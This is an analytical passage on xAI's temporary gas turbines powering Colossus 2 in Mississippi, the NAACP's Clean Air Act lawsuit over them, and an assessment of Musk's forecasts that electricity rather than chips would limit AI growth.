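The NAACP calculated the 1,700 tons for the 27 turbines described in its complaint. In October its lawyers estimated that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons, along with more than 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). Like those for Colossus 1, these figures are for the plant's "potential to emit", which assumes that the turbines run at full power all year. If xAI keeps a fifth of its turbines in reserve, as Musk's rule suggests, the actual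 emissions must be lower.

The plant's emissions are probably still high for its size. In April, only the 14 smallest turbines had the catalytic system that Shelby County required at Colossus 1. The other 13 used water injection, which cools the flame so that less nitrogen oxide forms. The NAACP estimates that the best available controls would cut emissions from those 13 by about 90% or more.

xAI has a state permit for a permanent plant with 41 turbines of other models, a capacity of 1,200 MW and a limit of 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That works out at about 0.35 tons per megawatt, against 3.4 for the 27 temporary turbines. So cleaner gas generation was clearly possible, but it takes longer to install. In January 2026 xAI was still fitting catalytic systems to turbines that had been due on the site in mid-December.

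### Is a turbine on a trailer a mobile source?

Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for controlling air pollution. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. In Mississippi, a company needs a permit before it builds a new stationary source of pollution. The state's rules contain 15 exclusions, including one for mobile sources, but according to the NAACP, none covers a machine just because it's temporary.

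In a July 2025 letter, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that the turbines were exempt because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, which made it mobile, and would leave within 12 months, which made it temporary. The department later said the federal requirements for "mobile" turbines didn't apply to temporary ones, DeSoto County News reported. Patrick Anderson of the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, replied, "Mobile, temporary, portable, whatever you want to call them, turbines need air permits."

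Federal law supports Anderson. The EPA's standards define a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". A turbine on a trailer fits this definition because it stands still while it generates power. The agency's January 2026 rule confirmed this reading. The state's 12-month limit doesn't help xAI much either, because the first three turbines reached it on 1 August 2026.

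A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year also needs a stricter federal permit. The owner has to show by computer modeling that the plant won't raise pollution in the surrounding air above federal limits, and has to install the best available pollution controls. Even the 27 turbines could emit nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold.

The permit for the permanent plant doesn't solve xAI's problem either. The NAACP says it covers none of the 27 temporary turbines, and under Mississippi's rules a new permit doesn't excuse earlier violations. In emails about the application, EPA and state employees mentioned a "rush to get this permit finalized". Voltgrid News reported that Mississippi has since upheld the permit.

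### *NAACP v. X.AI*

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in Mississippi on 14 April 2026. It asked the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order better pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On 6 May it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines before the trial.

An order to stop would hurt xAI far more than the fines. The maximum penalty for a full year is about $45 million per violation. According to Gaffney, the energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so four or five megawatts of computing could cover that penalty. Even if a court counted dozens of violations, a company that has spent billions on GPUs might prefer paying the fines to waiting for a permit.

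On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams (2026). The department argued that cutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said under oath that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI itself told the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, that the armed forces rely on Grok for targeting.

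A sudden shutdown could well disrupt Grok. That is a reason to give xAI time to install pollution controls or find other power, but a weak reason to end the lawsuit. xAI also shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, according to Epoch AI. If power ran short, xAI could presumably prioritize military work over its commercial customers, although its contracts might make that expensive.

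The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the proceedings, because Judge Debra M. Brown hadn't yet ruled. Soon afterward, on 19 October, Brown ruled that the Justice Department could join the case but had no right to end it on its own. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that later that week the department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the suit.

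On 30 October, Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. xAI had argued that it relied on the state's exemption and that lawsuits by private groups under the Clean Air Act were unconstitutional. Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that Brown found the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but that the court didn't have to follow it. She ruled that the turbines weren't mobile sources under Mississippi's plan. She also rejected the constitutional argument, reasoning that citizen groups sue on their own behalf and so don't exercise the federal government's executive power.

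The October rulings did not decide whether xAI had broken the law or what it would owe. But Brown rejected the mobile-source exemption, which was xAI's main legal argument. The regulator's letter could still help the company when the court sets any penalty, since xAI asked the state before it installed the turbines.

### Noise and smog in Southaven

The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant, and an elementary school is a mile away, according to Earthjustice. Taylor Logsdon, who lives in nearby Colonial Hills, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake. Gaffney compared the sound to a plane that takes off and never leaves, and wrote that a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle it. A nurse who rents a house less than a mile from the turbines sleeps with earplugs, according to the NAACP. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that Musk was trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes,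 partly to settle the noise complaints and partly to house construction workers.

DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, officially meets the federal limit for ozone, but the NAACP says monitors there have recorded levels above it for several years. The pollution predates the plant, so high ozone readings alone can't show how much the turbines add. Still, thousands of tons of nitrogen oxides a year would be a large addition in any county, and Earthjustice says the plant's potential emissions are among the highest in the country. NAACP members say they spend less time outdoors and have fewer relatives over because they worry about the exhaust.

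### A grid connection after 20 months

Colossus 2 is now getting a large grid connection too. TVA's board approved a supply of more than 100 MW in August 2026, and xAI agreed to build the lines and voltage transformers. On 29 November Musk posted that the company was connecting the site at 500 kV for "almost a gigawatt of additional power". TVA hadn't confirmed his figure as of that day, according to Voltgrid News. The next day The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported that the connection was official, more than 20 months after xAI had bought the warehouse.

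xAI is also installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries, Knuhtsen and colleagues reported. With a 40% allowance for cooling, the site needs about 1,320 MW at full load, so the batteries could run it for more than four hours. Batteries on this scale could carry the GPUs through cuts in grid power like the ones xAI accepted at Colossus 1, which last two to four hours.

If the grid supplies almost a gigawatt, xAI could remove about half of its temporary turbines. Removing the disputed turbines ended the appeal over Colossus 1, but doing the same in Mississippi may not end the case there, because the NAACP is also seeking penalties for the days the turbines have already run.

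## The forecast restated in 2026 and checked against supply

Musk restated the forecast in January 2026, when xAI was already running at least 27 gas turbines in Southaven. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January, he told Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, that electrical power was the limiting factor for AI. Fortune reported him as saying that the industry would soon make more chips than it could turn on, "maybe even later this year". He made an exception for China, where electricity output is growing quickly. *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* (Akram, 2026) reports that Musk saw solar power as the main remedy and that Tesla and SpaceX were each working toward making up to 100 GW of solar equipment a year in the United States.

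Two weeks later Musk gave a longer version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and to John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. He expected chips to start piling up unused toward the end of 2026, because chip output was growing exponentially while electricity output outside China was almost flat. He meant only chips in large clusters, because Tesla's cars and robots, which also contain chips, can charge at night and at many places on the grid. He said chips would be the limit again in three to four years, and he worried more about memory than about processors.

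### Turbine blades, solar panels and orbit

Patel objected that energy makes up only 10 to 15% of the total cost of owning a data center. On those figures, doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by 10 to 15%, which seems too little to limit growth. Musk answered that the problem was availability, and said that a utility takes a year just to study a large connection. Collison asked why companies didn't all build their own power plants, as xAI had done, and Musk replied that turbine makers had sold out through 2030, according to the Cheeky Pint transcript.

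Collison also suggested solar panels, since Texas and Nevada have plenty of private land. Musk agreed that solar would have been easier for Colossus but blamed permits and import tariffs. Fortune reported that tariffs on Southeast Asian solar equipment were as high as 3,500%. The tariffs explain why cheap Asian panels haven't solved the problem, but a government could lift them much faster than anyone could build a turbine factory.

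Musk traced the turbine shortage to the blades, which spin, and the vanes, which stay still and steer the gas. He said that only three companies in the world cast these parts, and that buyers could get everything else 12 to 18 months sooner. *马斯克筹建铸造厂自产燃气轮机叶片，欲解决AI算力电力瓶颈* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), counts three or four independent foundries. It also puts the order backlog of GE Vernova, a leading turbine maker, at 116 GW. That is nearly a quarter of average US power use, which is about 500 GW.

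The parts are hard to make because the gas around them can exceed 1,600 °C, above the melting point of their nickel alloys, so each blade needs fine cooling channels inside. The foundry pours the alloy into a ceramic mold in a vacuum and lets it solidify slowly from one end, so that the crystals grow along the length of the blade. The boundaries between crystals are weak points, and growing the crystals lengthwise leaves few boundaries across the direction in which rotation pulls the blade.

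On 30 August 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would cast gas turbine blades and vanes itself in Bastrop, Texas. He said this would bring turbines into service up to 18 months sooner, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX To Build Foundry For Gas Turbine Blades* (Kachru, 2026). SpaceX already uses similar alloys and casting methods for its rocket engine pumps. But a rocket part runs for less than an hour at a time, and a power plant's blades have to last tens of thousands of hours. SpaceX also needs a turbine maker willing to install its blades, so the foundry probably won't add much power in 2027. *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Can Accelerate Natural Gas Turbines by 18 Months* (Benzinga, 2026) reported that Musk regards gas as a temporary source of power until solar has grown.

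The claim that turbines are "sold out through 2030" also needs qualifying, because the backlog is for new machines. A company that accepts smaller, rented and less efficient ones can still get power. xAI apparently added nearly 1,300 MW of temporary turbines in Southaven between April and July 2026.

Musk's long-term answer is to put data centers in orbit. He told Patel and Collison that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months, perhaps 30, because a solar panel there produces about five times as much energy as on the ground and needs no batteries for the night. Patel estimated that 100 GW would take about 10,000 launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket, which is more than one an hour for a year. *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space* (Goldman, 2026) collected replies from experts. Josep Miquel Jornet, an engineering professor at Northeastern University, called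 two to three years unrealistic at the promised scale and noted that a vacuum has no air to carry heat away. Jeff Thornburg, who led the development of SpaceX's Raptor engine, likes the idea but expects mass production only after 2030. Patel's cost figure also weakens Musk's case. If energy is 10 to 15% of the total cost, even free electricity would offset only a small increase in other costs, including launches and GPUs that nobody can repair. The US Federal Communications Commission has opened SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites to public comment but hasn't authorized it, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026).

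### What would count as a hit

Musk's wording is loose enough that a sympathetic reader could call almost any delay a success. The table sets a minimum for each claim.

| Claim | Due | What would count as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage transformers run short (February 2024) | 2024 | Waits and prices stay far above their pre-pandemic level, and the shortage delays AI data centers |
| Not enough electricity to run all the chips (February 2024) | 2025 | A large AI company owns GPUs that it can't power |
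| Chips pile up unused (January and February 2026) | End of 2026 | Several companies hold large idle stocks, or cut GPU orders for lack of power |
| Chips are the limit again (February 2026) | 2029 to 2030 | Sites with power stand waiting for GPUs |
| Space is the cheapest place for AI (February 2026) | February 2029 | Computing in orbit costs less than the same computing on land |

### Voltage transformers and electricity

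Voltage transformers stayed scarce. Wood Mackenzie estimated in August 2025 that American supply of large transformers would fall 30% short of demand that year, and supply of distribution transformers 10% short. Large transformers cost 77% more than in 2019, and the average wait for one was 128 weeks, slightly longer than in 2024. A year later, *Musk tackles key AI power bottleneck with in-house turbine foundry* (Hsiao, 2026) described power equipment as no less constrained than chips.

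The 2024 claim was right about the shortage, but the evidence that the shortage delayed AI data centers is weaker and inconclusive. It doesn't seem to have delayed the new substation for Colossus 1. Data centers often wait for several things at once, so even a builder may not know which one caused the longest delay.

Electricity output in the United States isn't quite flat. It grew by roughly 2 to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration. On about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, growth of 2.5% adds

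100 TWh / 8,760 hours ≈ 11 GW

of average power each year, which AI has to share with every other new use. Connecting new plants is slow as well. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its connection request to operation. In January 2026 the Trump administration and 13 governors pressed PJM, the operator of the country's largest grid, to let technology companies bid for 15-year contracts to build power plants, Fortune reported.

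The clearest support for Musk's 2025 date came from Microsoft. In a podcast interview late that year, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He said this was already his problem, and that he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling in place. His account meets the test in the table by Musk's date. But Nadella didn't say how many chips were idle, and a shortage of finished buildings isn't the same as a shortage of power plants. His account fits the local reading of Musk's forecast much better than the national one.

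### Did chips pile up in 2026?

By the end of August 2026, Musk had posted that, by a "consensus estimate", about 15 GW of the AI computing produced in 2027 couldn't be turned on that year. He wrote that builders needed voltage transformers, wiring, liquid cooling, huge chillers and networking as well as power. Musk didn't name the forecasters behind the consensus in the post, which 24/7 Wall St. reprinted in *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026).

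Three days later Musk addressed the G20, the group of major economies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Musk warns G20 of a 15 gigawatt AI power shortfall by 2027* (2026) reproduces a Grok bot's summary that Musk reposted. According to the summary, he said the power crisis had already begun, raised the estimate of the shortfall to "at least" 15 GW and put growth in AI chip production at 40 to 50%. In February, Patel had estimated the world's AI computing at 20 to 25 GW, so the chips left idle by a 15 GW shortfall would equal 60 to 75% of that. SpaceX rents out GPUs that already have power, which gives Musk a commercial reason to talk about a shortage of them.

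There is little evidence that unpowered chips piled up on that scale in 2026, though companies have good reason not to disclose billions of dollars of idle hardware. Epoch AI estimates that chip sales, measured in computing power, were still growing about 2.5-fold a year through the middle of the year. Buyers who couldn't power the chips they had would eventually order fewer. According to *SpaceX строит собственные электростанции* (Jin, 2026), Musk cited Google and Anthropic, which both rent computing from SpaceX, as examples of the shortage. But SpaceX supplies the chips and the power together, so the contracts don't show which of the two its customers lacked. On the evidence up to early December, the forecast for late 2026 looks wrong, and Musk has again pushed back his date for the electricity shortage.

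The chip shortage never really ended. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory that sits beside the processor in a GPU, said in October 2025 that customers had already booked its entire output for 2026. In January 2026, the same month as the Davos talk, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that cloud companies had described TSMC's chips as their bottleneck. Musk told Patel that he had asked TSMC, Samsung and the memory maker Micron to build factories faster and had offered to buy everything they made.

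SpaceX's plans for 2027 also assume that chips will be short. On an earnings call on 4 August, Musk set a target of 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, but said he expected about 15 GW after delays. He said the GPUs would amount to "closer to 10 GW than 5 GW". New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* (2026) reported that SpaceX would build more power capacity than its first GPUs needed, because GPUs cost far more than the equipment around them, and would add chips as they arrived.

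Part of the gap between 15 GW and 10 GW may be overhead. Musk's sizing rule for Colossus 2 multiplies the hardware's power needs by about 1.7 to cover cooling and spare generators. If the 15 GW counts generation, it could support about 9 GW of computing hardware, which would leave few racks empty. Still, a company that builds power first and waits for GPUs evidently expects chips to be the limiting factor, and Musk had forecast that shortage for 2029 or 2030.

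Musk's figures for chip supply are hard to reconcile. On the August call he said demand for AI computing was growing 200% a year and supply only 20%, according to Statementdog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Four weeks later he told the G20 that chip production was rising at twice that 20% rate. Both figures could be true if in August he meant only computing that has the electricity to run, but SpaceX's own capacity and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that supply is growing far faster than 20%.

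Musk plans to address the limited chip supply with Terafab, a chip plant in Texas that Tesla and SpaceX would run jointly (Carlson and Grush, 2026). SpaceX said in October that Terafab would make chips in volume in 2028, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That date is optimistic given Musk's own estimate, which he gave Patel in February, that a new chip factory takes five years from the start of construction to high-volume production.

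### The case that power won't stop growth

Analysts at Epoch AI and elsewhere accept that grid connections are slow and turbines are scarce. They argue that AI companies can pay to get around both problems because computing is worth more than the electricity it uses. In their view, power constraints delay data centers and make them more expensive but don't stop growth.

At $100 per megawatt-hour, a megawatt running all year costs

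8,760 MWh × $100 ≈ $0.88 million.

Cleanview estimates yearly earnings of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt. At that rate, a one-month delay costs about $0.8 million to $1 million per megawatt, roughly as much as paying double the electricity price for a year. A company in that position should buy almost any power it can get sooner.

xAI chose on-site gas. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect more than 40 GW of data centers with on-site power by 2028. Solar panels with batteries avoid the exhaust and the wait for turbines, but they need land, and batteries are becoming scarce too. Musk said in October that Tesla had nearly sold out its 2027 production of Megapacks (鲍 2026, *特斯拉电话会*). Tesla also said that the supply of battery cells was limiting its current production.

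Flexible use of the grid may be the cheapest option. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025), a Duke University study, estimated that the American grid could take 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their annual use. For a data center, that equals about 22 hours at full power each year. Colossus 1 already has an agreement to reduce its use in this way.

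Musk made much the same point to Patel when he explained why power wouldn't limit Tesla's robots. He said American plants can produce more than 1,000 GW at peak while average use is 500 GW, which leaves 500 GW for anything that charges at night. He overstated the spare capacity, because solar plants don't run at night and other plants need maintenance. But a data center with batteries as large as those at Colossus 2 can also charge them when there is spare capacity, as a robot can.

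The main weakness in the case is that outbidding others gets one buyer more equipment but doesn't increase the industry's total supply in the short term. If foundries can cast blades for only a limited number of turbines in 2027, higher prices will determine who gets them but won't add any that year. Musk is right about that. Over three or four years, though, high prices bring new factories, older turbines and substitutes into use, which makes Patel's objection much stronger. The estimate of 15 GW idle in 2027 and the claim that growth will continue to 2030 could therefore both be right.

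SpaceX's computing capacity rose from 400 MW in mid-2025 to 1.4 GW a year later, and Fortune reported that the company expected more than 2 GW by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 946 MW for Colossus 2, plus roughly 300 MW for Colossus 1, gives about 1.25 GW, which is close to the 1.4 GW.

On 20 October, SpaceX raised its target for the end of 2027 to 13 GW or more. To reach that, it would have to add about 11 GW in one year, after adding 1 GW in the year to mid-2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues think this is possible. By early November they had found 3.6 GW under construction, sites for more than 9 GW, and more than 8 GW of power to run them. They noted that SpaceX now builds so quickly that it often finds the power for a site midway through construction.

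SpaceX may run short of money before it runs short of power. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that meeting the target would cost at least $225 billion in 2027. SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so it would have to spend about three and a half times as fast. It probably can't meet the target, but even 6 GW would triple the capacity it expects to have at the end of 2026.

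### The fastest builder and the best models

Musk told Patel that "whichever company can scale hardware the fastest will be the leader" and that this would most likely be xAI. He reasoned that ideas spread between AI companies as staff change jobs, usually within about six months, so no company keeps an advantage in methods for long. On this reasoning, once power limits every company, the one that can turn on the most chips should lead.

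xAI did build quickly. Knuhtsen and colleagues think SpaceX may be the fastest data center builder in the world, and no other site had as much computing power as Colossus 2. But the strongest public models at the end of the year came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Grok wasn't leading.

Two of those three companies had become SpaceX's customers. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, and Google signed a deal in June. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) reported that SpaceX's AI division took in $2.6 billion in the second quarter, up 247% from a year earlier, but lost $1.26 billion. One unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue. Musk now expects to use only about 10% of SpaceX's computing to train Grok.

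The rentals partly support Musk's claim. Anthropic and Google wouldn't pay a competitor for computing if hardware didn't matter, and SpaceX's finance chief said the contracts paid back their cost in less than a year. But if computing alone decided who led, xAI would have had a strong reason to keep Colossus 1 for itself. A company's total computing also matters more than its largest site. Anthropic can train both at Amazon's site in New Carlisle and on Colossus 1, and its contract let it benefit from xAI's fast construction.
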